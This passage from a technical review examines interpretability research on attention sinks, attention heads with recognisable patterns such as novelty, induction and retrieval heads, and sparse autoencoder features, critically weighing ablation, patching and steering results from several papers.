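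Providing the pathway did not stop attention from broadcasting on the toy task, where one token still received 91% of the attention in the second layer. Adding a training penalty on the part of the attention output common to all tokens reduced the highest share to 6%, with almost no change in error (0.144, compared with 0.140).

They then trained four image models for 50 passes through ImageNet. The table gives the number of sinks per image, ImageNet accuracy, and scores on two datasets where the model must label every part of a picture. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

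| Model | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks | ImageNet | ADE20K | VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.602 | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Gated | 0.00 | 3.80 | 0.610 | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.549 | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| All three | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.606 | 0.217 | 0.610 |

Gating eliminated the no-op sinks, but broadcast sinks became about 40 times as common. The model with the fewest sinks had the worst scores on all three tests. Fesser and colleagues conclude that changing how a model suppresses updates also changes how it shares information, and that the number of sinks is a poor measure of quality.

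The rise in broadcast sinks is much better established than the fall in no-op sinks. Fesser and colleagues counted a token as a sink if 90% of tokens gave it at least half of their attention, and the ordinary model had very few sinks of any kind across 368 heads. When they required this of every token, the ordinary model had only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so gating had almost none to remove. The gated model still had 1.56 broadcast sinks per image, compared with 0.02 in the ordinary model.

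It is less certain that the new sinks broadcast anything. A sink counted as a broadcast if its value vector was at least half as long as the average for other tokens in the head. In the gated model, the gate acts after the values are combined, so a head could attend to a token with an ordinary value vector and then close its gate, and the sink would still count as a broadcast. Some no-ops were probably counted as broadcasts in this way, because gating removes the pressure to shorten the sink's value vector. Zeroing the sinks' values in the gated model would show how many of the 3.80 reach the residual stream.

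The comparison of scores is also not tightly controlled. Fesser and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so the small differences between the ordinary, gated and combined models could be due to chance. The two models with the global pathway also started from a different scaling of their layers' outputs.

### Removing sinks from Stable Diffusion 3

DINOv2 and OpenCLIP analyse images, whereas a diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. In Stable Diffusion 3, prompt words and image patches attend to one another in the same layers.

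Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether this model needs its sinks. Because the sinks change between steps, Wu and Summa identified them separately in each head at every step, as the tokens that received the most attention on average. In layer 12, where attention was most concentrated, the top token received about 9.5% of the attention, far less than the first token receives in many language-model heads. The first token in the sequence was almost never the sink, and more than 99.9% of the sinks were text tokens.

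Wu and Summa generated pictures for 553 prompts with and without masking the sinks, using the same random noise for both versions. They measured how well each picture matched its prompt with CLIP-T, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the prompt. Typical scores were about 0.33. They had decided beforehand to treat a change of less than 0.002 as negligible.

| Tokens masked per head | Layers | Change in CLIP-T | 95% confidence interval |
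|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −0.0005 | −0.0017 to +0.0007 |
| 1 | 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | −0.0001 to +0.0020 |
| 5 | 12 | +0.0011 | +0.0003 to +0.0020 |

Two of the intervals reach the edge of the margin, but on the side of a better match, so none includes a meaningful loss. Evaluation with a separate model that answers questions about images also showed no difference. In SDXL, an earlier generator with a different architecture, masking sinks in the middle of the network had no detectable effect on CLIP-T over 100 prompts.

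The pictures themselves changed a good deal. Wu and Summa measured the change with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look and is zero for identical ones. In a test with 64 prompts, they masked one token in every head of layer 12. Masking the top sink gave an LPIPS of 0.347, compared with 0.053 for a random token. With five tokens masked, the figures were 0.436 and 0.104. The subject of the picture usually remained, but the layout, viewpoint and style often changed.

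### Whether a changed picture shows a function

Wu and Summa's results support their conclusion that sinks are not necessary for matching the prompt. In places they go further and call the most attended tokens "non-functional", which is hard to reconcile with the changed pictures. The closest fit among the four meanings of "does no work" set out earlier is a component whose effect the chosen test doesn't measure.

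One could reasonably discount the change, because starting from different noise also produces a different picture that matches the prompt equally well, and no particular noise pattern is needed for the match. Masking the sinks might likewise lead the model to another acceptable picture. The sinks may be dispensable for someone who wants any good picture of a red bicycle, but they matter more for editing a picture or generating the frames of a video, where the result has to stay consistent, as Wu and Summa acknowledge.

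But images scored lower on HPS-v2, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer, when ten high-attention tokens were masked than when ten random tokens were. The gap was 0.005, and it grew to 0.020 with 50 tokens, although CLIP-T scores still did not change significantly. Wu and Summa used the prompts from GenEval, a benchmark designed to check the objects in a picture, but did not run its object detector, so they could have missed a wrong number of objects or a misplaced one.

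The sixfold difference is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the random tokens matched the sinks only in number. The model processes thousands of image patches, so unless the random choice was limited to text, most of the chosen tokens were patches that received very little attention. Masking a token that receives a tenth of the attention should change the output more. When Wu and Summa masked only the most attended image tokens, LPIPS was 0.037, compared with 0.160 for the text sinks. Part of the effect may come from disturbing the prompt, whatever role the sinks have. Random text tokens, or a group of tokens that together receive as much attention as the sink, would make a better comparison.

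The experiment also doesn't show whether these sinks are no-ops or broadcasts, because masking redirects attention to other tokens, which disrupted both kinds of sink in DINOv2. Zeroing the value vectors would distinguish them. Wu and Summa altered value vectors in a smaller test, but they seem to have targeted the first token in the sequence, which is almost never a sink in this model.

### Sinks in diffusion language models

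Some language models also work by diffusion, filling in a row of mask tokens over many steps. Every token can attend to every other. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) found sinks in three of these models, often on white space, punctuation or mask tokens. The sinks moved as the text filled in in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, but mostly stayed in place in MMaDA-8B.

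Rulli and colleagues masked the strongest sinks in each head and compared the effect with the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which generates text from left to right. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K math problems.

| Model | No sinks masked | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 76% | 75% | 73% | 55% |
| Dream-7B | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| MMaDA-8B | 54% | 53% | 54% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

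On a programming benchmark, masking one sink did no measurable harm to the diffusion models, while Llama's score fell from 66% to zero.

Rulli and colleagues suggest that diffusion models are more robust to sink masking than left-to-right models because they fill in only the tokens they are most confident about at each step. If masking a sink makes some predictions less certain, a diffusion model can leave those tokens for later, whereas a left-to-right model has to commit to every token in turn. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

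The comparison may also exaggerate the difference. Rulli and colleagues chose which tokens to mask from the attention map of the previous step. This always catches the sink in Llama, where it stays in place, but may miss it in a diffusion model, where it can move between steps. Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, found that sink positions varied by orders of magnitude more between steps in LLaDA and Dream than in two left-to-right models. MMaDA is a useful check because its sinks are mostly stable, and it too tolerated the loss of one or five, but many of its layers had no clear sinks. Rulli and colleagues also didn't test the effect of masking random tokens, so the drops at ten masked tokens may have little to do with sinks.

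Myrzakhan and colleagues used the instability to decide which of a model's weights to delete. Standard methods keep weights that respond to large activations, and the team modified them to give less influence to activations on sink tokens. With half of LLaDA's weights removed, this change raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 52.70% to 53.18% for one standard method and from 52.34% to 52.36% for another. Sinks evidently need no special protection during pruning, but the gains are small, and the pruned models could still form sinks when they ran.

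*One Token Is Enough* (2026) suggests that diffusion language models do benefit from sinks. It reports that the moving sink consistently has the smallest norm of any token, which would be consistent with a no-op. Giving the models a dedicated sink token in a stable position consistently improved performance. A model can apparently tolerate losing an unreliable sink and still perform better with a reliable one.

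## Attention heads with recognisable patterns

Some attention heads attend to tokens that seem relevant to the task, such as the one symbol in a sequence that differs from the rest. This suggests a function more clearly than attention to a separator or first token does. But removing these heads sometimes does little harm to the model's performance, and an attention pattern can help predict what a model will do even when the model does not rely on that pattern.

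### A sequence task for people and models

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave language models abstract sequences to complete. Each of the eight patterns had seven visible elements and one missing. For example, after three solved examples of the same pattern with different words, a model might see "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" (AAABAAA) and should answer "risk" (B). The 17 models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and got between 25% and 87.5% of the multiple-choice questions right.

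In an earlier study, volunteers completed the same icon patterns while an eye tracker followed their gaze and EEG electrodes recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Pinier and colleagues averaged the signal from the front of the scalp in the 600 milliseconds after the eyes settled on an icon, producing one waveform per pattern. They measured how much the waveforms differed for each of the 28 pairs of patterns, then did the same with the outputs of each attention head. An attention head's brain score is the rank correlation between the two sets of differences. The score is high if patterns that produce similar brain signals also produce similar outputs from the attention head.

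They also gave each head a patching score, which estimates its effect on the answer. They scrambled the pattern in the prompt and estimated how much the probability of the right answer would rise if they replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts. They calculated this estimate from gradients, using a method called attribution patching, which avoids a separate run for every head. Brain scores and patching scores were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.017 across the models.

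### Novelty and repetition heads

Pinier and colleagues grouped the 20 Llama-3.1-70B heads with the highest brain scores by how they attended to the seven symbols. Nine "novelty" heads attended more to the symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Seven "repetition" heads attended more to repeated symbols, and the other four resembled both groups. The researchers averaged each group's attention into a template and compared every head in every model with each template.

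Grouping each model's top 20 heads from scratch produced similar patterns, with a novelty-like group in all 17 models and a repetition-like group in 13. On average, the novelty pattern matched 44% of the top 20 heads and 47% of all heads, so it is not specific to heads with high brain scores. The repetition pattern matched 23% of the top 20 and 18% of all heads.

Novelty heads also attended to the icons that people looked at. With each position's average across patterns subtracted, their attention correlated positively in every model with the time people spent on each icon (0.37 on average), while the correlation for repetition heads was always negative (−0.29 on average). Without that subtraction, the correlation for novelty heads was slightly negative too.

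In five of the eight patterns, the odd symbol is also the answer. The correlation between novelty attention and gaze was 0.47 for those five patterns and only 0.12 for the other three, so people and heads may both have been attending to the answer rather than to rarity. Heads with high patching scores also attended to the odd symbol in those five patterns, so attention to it does not distinguish heads that affect the answer from heads that do not.

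### Removing the two families

Pinier and colleagues then zeroed progressively more heads in order of each score, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing the same number of random heads. One of the scores was a concept score, which is high if a head's output is similar for the same pattern in different words, languages and answer formats. The table shows the largest extra loss, averaged over the 17 models.

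| Heads removed in order of | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Match with the repetition template | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Match with the novelty template | at most 0.3 points | – |

Removing novelty heads lowered accuracy less than removing random heads over most of the range. With 30% of heads removed, the difference was 14 points. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 of the 5,120 heads in order of novelty lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing 800 at random lowered it to below 50%, and removing 800 by patching score lowered it to zero.

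The researchers tested whether novelty heads matter for eight other tasks by removing them from Llama-3.1-70B. The tasks included retrieval from a long text, working out what a pronoun refers to, and predicting prose. On seven tasks, removing novelty heads did less damage than the median removal of random heads. On the eighth, predicting prose, the damage was within the range for random removals. Removing the heads with the highest attribution scores for each task did severe damage, which shows that the tests could detect important heads.

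The heads might also have mattered earlier in training. Pinier and colleagues tested this by following a fixed set of novelty heads through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. The heads' attention grew closer to its final pattern. Measures of how strongly they copied tokens and helped to predict repeated sequences also rose, but never reached the comparison thresholds. In the final model, removing the 32 heads closest to the novelty template lowered accuracy on the pattern task only from 42.5% to 39.5%. These results count against the idea that the heads are left over from a stage when they did more.

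### What the removals do not exclude

The random heads matched the novelty heads in number but not in layer, and a smaller test in the paper's appendix suggests that layer matters a great deal. In Llama-3.1-70B, the 130 heads closest to the repetition template lie in layers 16 to 35 of 80, and removing them lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers lowered it by 15 points. Within those layers, removing the novelty heads reduced accuracy more than removing the repetition heads, which is the reverse of the main result.

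The same test makes the repetition heads look less important. Removing 25 heads with neither pattern, drawn from the same layers, lowered the score by 3.8 points on average and reduced the log probability of the right answer by more than removing all 130 repetition heads did. Removing repetition heads may therefore have done more damage in the main comparison because of their position in the network. Pinier and colleagues did not remove 130 random heads from these layers, so it is unclear whether novelty heads matter more or less than their neighbours.

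Redundancy is another possibility. If almost half of all heads match the novelty template, removing the 15% that match it most closely leaves many similar heads in place, and these may perform the same function.

Many novelty heads may also have been performing no-ops. The templates use each symbol's share of the attention that goes to the seven symbols, not of all attention. A head that gives 99% of its attention to the first token can still count as a novelty head if most of the remaining 1% goes to the odd symbol. This could be common, since Barbero and colleagues found that most heads in this model attend mainly to the first token on ordinary texts. It would also explain why removing novelty heads did less damage than removing random ones. Measuring the length of the heads' outputs on the sequence task would test this.

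### Induction heads

Induction heads have the best-known recognisable pattern. When a token A appears a second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed A the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that token again. Researchers had credited these heads with few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They chose the function-vector heads by patching on few-shot tasks. Heads that scored highly on one measure tended to score fairly highly on the other. To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, the researchers removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters,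 this lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

This result follows partly from the experiment's design, because sparing the function-vector heads also spares the induction heads with the largest measured effect on similar tasks. It does show that the attention pattern is not enough to make a head important for few-shot learning. The remaining induction heads still have an effect elsewhere. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models.

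*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) gives evidence that the pattern does pick out useful heads. Sabry and Belz trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the strongest induction pattern. Scores on simple word tasks fell by 15% to 23%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered scores by about 4% in the two larger models but raised them by 17% in the smallest, so the measurements are noisy. Sabry and Belz did not separate induction heads from function-vector heads, and their models were small, so their results are compatible with those of Yin and Steinhardt.

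Sabry and Belz also tried to strengthen the pattern by mixing short repeated strings of random tokens into the training text. In the two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but the models did not become more dependent on them. Removing the heads lowered scores by only 5% to 14.5%, less than in the matching models trained on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz suggest that the added repetition produced several induction heads that could substitute for one another.

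### Choosing heads by what they write

The difference between where a head reads and what it writes matters most when a model has to infer an answer rather than copy it. Suppose a long document mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the model must say which character lives in Paris. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write output that makes the model more likely to answer "Yuki".

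An established method for finding retrieval heads, from Wu and colleagues, credits a head when the token it attends to most is in the relevant passage and matches the token the model produces. This works for literal copying but would miss the head in the example. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) reports that the top head's score by this method fell from 0.97 on literal questions to 0.03 on questions that require inference.

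Their alternative, LOCOS, measures how much a head's output directly supports the right answer. The contribution from one attended token is

φ = u · (α f(x))

where α f(x) is the token's contribution to the head's output, whose length Kobayashi and colleagues measured, and u is the vector that the model uses to score the answer token at the end. Unlike that length, φ counts only the part of the contribution that points towards the answer. In one illustration, a head with a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" contributes about 0 because its output is unrelated to "Yuki", while a head with a weight of 0.08 contributes 1.3.

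LOCOS adds up φ over the relevant passage and subtracts the contribution from an average stretch of the same length elsewhere. If a 12-token passage contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, the score is

4.7 − (12 / 2,988) × 58.3 ≈ 4.5

The subtraction removes heads that support the answer wherever they attend, for example because the answer is a common word.

Gema and colleagues then ablated the top heads in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They replaced each head's query with its average, so that its attention no longer depended on the current token's query. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on questions that require inference. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1.

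| How they chose the 50 heads | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Matching tokens, on questions that require inference | 0.337 |
| Matching tokens, on literal questions | 0.292 |
| Attention to the passage compared with elsewhere | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads never took the score below 0.358. The method in the fourth row uses the same subtraction as LOCOS, but with attention weights in place of φ. It did much better than matching tokens, so a good part of LOCOS's advantage comes from measuring where heads attend more accurately, not from measuring what they write.

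The benefit of measuring what heads write also varies between models. LOCOS clearly beat the attention-only version in three of the six models and roughly matched it in two. It did worse in Gemma-3-27B, scoring 0.369 after 20 heads were ablated, compared with 0.118 for attention alone. A likely weakness is that φ captures only a head's direct effect on the output and misses its effects through later layers. Correcting for some of these later effects closed much of the gap when many heads were ablated, but made the choice of the first few heads worse.

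Removing the heads LOCOS picks could hurt performance simply because they push towards the right answer, whatever they have to do with retrieval. Gema and colleagues therefore ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as supporting the answer from outside the passage, and performance hardly changed. This only partly answers the objection, because a head also gets a negative score if it writes against the answer from inside the passage, and there is no reason to expect harm from removing such a head. Stronger evidence is that the models could still answer general-knowledge and arithmetic questions after losing the top LOCOS heads, since removing heads that simply supported any right answer would have hurt performance there too.

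On two other benchmarks with long texts, ablating LOCOS heads did the most damage in only six of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Gema and colleagues also patched heads one at a time in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Of the ten heads that ranked highest in this test, only two in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the top ten by LOCOS score. The LOCOS heads matter as a group, but the score does not reliably predict the effect of a single head.

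### Patterns that predict behaviour on new data

An attention pattern can be informative about a model without causing its behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string fitted two rules equally well:

- counting: accept if there are as many opening as closing brackets;
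- nesting: accept if the brackets also pair up in the right order.

A string such as (()) satisfies both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and ((( satisfies neither. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like these, but they could have done so by learning either rule. The test strings, such as )(, had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a model that counts should accept them and a model that tracks nesting should reject them.

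Li and colleagues tried to predict the rule from attention on familiar strings alone. They called a position a violation if more brackets had closed than opened by that point. In some heads, the final token's attention separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the test strings. Of the models that rejected most of the test strings, 32% had no such head. Some of these may track nesting with nearly uniform attention, which Wen and colleagues had shown to be possible.

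Training settings also helped predict which rule a model had learned, because depth and weight decay strongly affect this. When one nesting model was compared with one other model, both new, rankings based on the heads placed the nesting model higher 85% of the time, and rankings based on the settings alone did so 95% of the time. Attention patterns were most useful for models with an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay, where the heads were right 73% of the time and the settings 54%, close to chance.

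To test whether the models relied on these patterns, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend evenly to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. On the test strings, the effect depended on the kind of head:

- Violation-detecting heads always favour violations. Models with these heads rejected fewer test strings after the ablation, so the pattern had supported the nesting rule.
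- Sign-matching heads favour violations only if the string also ends on one. Models with these heads rejected more test strings after the ablation, so the pattern had worked against the rule that it predicted.

But this division uses the heads' attention on the test strings. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their attention on familiar strings, as they did for the prediction, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds of head. About a quarter of sign-matching heads switch to favouring violations on the test strings. This weakens the finding that a pattern can oppose the rule it predicts, at least for prediction in practice, because anyone who can see a model's attention on the test strings can also see its answers.

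A second experiment gives a simpler example of an attention pattern that predicts which rule a model follows without helping the model follow it. Li and colleagues studied 79 models that turn statements into questions, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" The models could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. These rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", because the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main clause's is "does".

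In 59 of the 79 models, an early head gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention in at least 80% of familiar sentences. About 76% of these 59 models followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. The reported figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did so, so having such a head does predict rule-following, but only modestly. Ablating these heads changed the models' use of the rule by less than one percentage point on average and did not affect their performance on familiar sentences.

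A common cause would explain this. A model's representation of sentence structure may affect both its answer and where one of its heads attends. Flattening the head's attention would then leave the answer intact. Redundancy would produce the same result, and Li and colleagues suggest that backup components may hide the effect of ablation on familiar data. Either way, the prediction rests on a correlation across many models trained in similar ways. It could fail if a developer trained a model to hide the pattern, as Pruthi and colleagues did with attention to pronouns.

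### Heads with several behaviours

Both prediction and removal depend on a description of the head's pattern, and a description based on one dataset may cover only part of what the head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an Anthropic tool for viewing a head's attention across a broad range of text. They used it on heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, including one that earlier work had described as measuring line width. That head attends from one line break to the previous one.

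On other text, the same head does two unrelated things. The model splits a year such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that the behaviours are distinct inside the head as well as in the text. Even the description "years" was too broad, because when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Removing the head and testing the model only on line breaks would miss any harm to how the model handles dates or long words.

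A head with a narrow label can also have a more general function. Earlier work found a head that picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant across several kinds of text. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behaviour, though they have examined only a few examples and lack a description precise enough to test.

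Another head resembles the novelty heads but responds to oddities of meaning. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. This happens because the head's weights make a country's query point away from the keys of its own cities (with an average cosine similarity of −0.47), while the query is almost unrelated to the keys of foreign ones (0.01).

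In ordinary text, the pattern was much harder to recognise. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head was responding to a mismatch between countries, but a reader could not have told this from the word it attended to.

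## Sparse autoencoder features that activate strongly

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and so do some attention heads, such as the line-break head in Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many respond to one recognisable concept. A feature that is strongly active on text about hair may have little effect on what the model writes next, even though it looks like the part of the model that deals with hair.

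### From activations to labels

An SAE takes one token's vector x at a chosen layer, usually from the residual stream, and processes it in two steps:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder W_enc computes an activation for each feature, and σ sets most of these activations to zero. The decoder W_dec multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results. b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. Training brings x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping the activations sparse. Some SAEs encourage sparsity by penalizing the total activation, while TopK SAEs keep only the k largest activations, for example 64. In Gemma 2 2B, x has 2,304 entries, and published SAEs for the model have from 16,384 to about a million features.

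Suppose an SAE has to reproduce the vector (3, 4). It could use two features, the direction (1, 0) with an activation of 3 and (0, 1) with an activation of 4. If vectors pointing this way are common, it can instead learn the direction (0.6, 0.8) and use that one feature with an activation of 5. The SAE is trained only to reproduce the vector using few features, so its training doesn't depend on whether later layers use what a feature represents.

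To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages where the feature is most active. A person or another language model then describes what the passages have in common. The label therefore describes what activates the feature. To find out what the feature does, researchers have to intervene on it. Ablation subtracts the feature's activation times its direction from the model's activation vector, and steering adds a multiple of the direction.

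### Class-selective neurons in image models

Researchers had a similar dispute in 2018 about single neurons in image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly a neuron prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activity on its preferred class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A neuron that responds only to cats scores 1. Morcos and colleagues found that a neuron's selectivity poorly predicted how much accuracy fell when they removed it, and that removing highly selective neurons could have little effect on accuracy.

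Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that removing a single neuron hardly affects overall accuracy, but found that it can severely reduce accuracy on particular classes. The neuron's selectivity predicted that damage well. The damage barely changes overall accuracy because each class is a small part of the test. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes and loses 50 percentage points on one of them, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points.

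The cat neuron therefore did matter, at least for recognising cats. An SAE feature could likewise seem to have no effect because the test covers too little of what the feature affects. But some features have little effect even on the concept they are labelled with.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured separately what activates a feature and what the feature makes a model write. For each feature, they found the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output layer, then calculated two scores.

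The input score uses up to 100 texts in which the feature is strongly active. Each text contributes the token that activates the feature most strongly, and the score is the share of these tokens that are among the 20 promoted tokens.

For the output score, Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increased the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They compared the value of

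P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

before and after this change. Here r and p are the rank and probability of whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in P. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any likely token, and the score is nearly the same as the increase in probability.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B is most active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering produced a sentence about a teacher, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes words such as "hair" and "hairs" and has an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. With the right amount of steering, the model wrote fluently about a girl in a crowd with messy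 hair, but with too much it repeated "hair".

The "primary" feature does affect the output, since strong steering with it changed the text completely. It seems to encode which word has just occurred, and later layers then use that information to predict what usually follows. The output score misses this effect because it is based only on the feature's own 20 tokens.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in early layers mostly had high input scores but near-zero output scores, while those in late layers showed the reverse. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those that did were awkward to steer with. For example, steering with a feature that is active on "contact" made the model write "lenses".

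Selecting features by output score improved steering. Without selection, the feature's own tokens appeared about 0.5 to 0.6 times on average in each generated text of up to 20 tokens. With only the highest-scoring features, this rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. The improvement remained when Arad and colleagues considered only late layers, so the score does more than identify a feature's depth. But the test counts the same 20 feature tokens used for selection, which makes some improvement likely.

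AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. It combines ratings of whether the text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench's developers reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
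| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, measured against the published scores. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain was about 1.9 times in layer 20 and 1.2 times in layer 31. The filtered averages leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, so they don't apply to someone who needs one of those concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked about twice as well.

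### Why activations cannot predict an intervention

Calculating an output score requires intervening on every feature. Selecting features by how closely their activations follow the behaviour of interest would be easier, but Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that records of a model's activations and outputs do not in general determine what an intervention will do.

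Ordinary text produces only some combinations of activations. Suppose features A and B are always active together and to the same degree, and the output depends only on B. Records of activations and outputs would look the same if the output depended only on A. Ablating A would tell the two cases apart, but it creates a state that never occurred in the records, with B active and A inactive.

The proof generalises this example. If a function gives the correct output for every recorded activation, changing its slope in a direction along which those activations never vary leaves the fit unchanged but alters the predicted effect of an intervention in that direction. The predicted effect can have any size and either sign. Recording activations on more text helps only if the new activations vary in that direction.

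Someone with access to the model's weights can also use the gradient, which covers every direction. Attribution patching estimates an ablation's effect by multiplying the gradient by the change the ablation would make to the activations.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method based on activations had selected 39 features as relevant to questions about countries' languages. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the model's vectors only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both effects closely. But Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards, using a rule that required gradients to have chosen features better, so it doesn't show how common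 the problem is.

The main test covered GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as recalling facts and simple arithmetic. Ablating features one at a time showed whether removing each one raised or lowered the probability of the right answer. Among ablations that had any effect, gradients predicted the direction in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, which predicts the output from a feature's activation, was right in only 17% to 35% of them.

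The probe did worse than the 50% expected by chance because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. It used only the feature's activation at the last token, and many features are active only earlier in the prompt, so Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over the whole prompt. These almost never predicted zero, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient's for 16% to 54% of features, depending on the model and probe.

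Gradients are also limited because they describe only the effects of small changes. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues used gradients to predict which feature would have the largest steering effect per unit of change. The prediction was right in all 28 for small changes, in 16 when the change equalled the feature's largest observed activation, and in only 5 when it was five times as large. Random guessing would be right in about 3. Steering often needs large changes, so gradients can narrow down the candidates, but those candidates still have to be tested by steering with them.

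### Wider dictionaries

A larger dictionary can hold more specific features, but the number of features that matter need not grow in proportion. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared seven SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, ranging from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features. Each feature's activation was multiplied by its gradient, and the magnitude of the product was averaged over 200 texts. Features that scored above a fixed threshold were called causal.

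| Features in the dictionary | Features that are ever noticeably active | Features above the causal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 15,973 | 328 |
| 1,048,576 | 249,566 | 1,427 |
| Growth: 64-fold | 15.6-fold | 4.35-fold |

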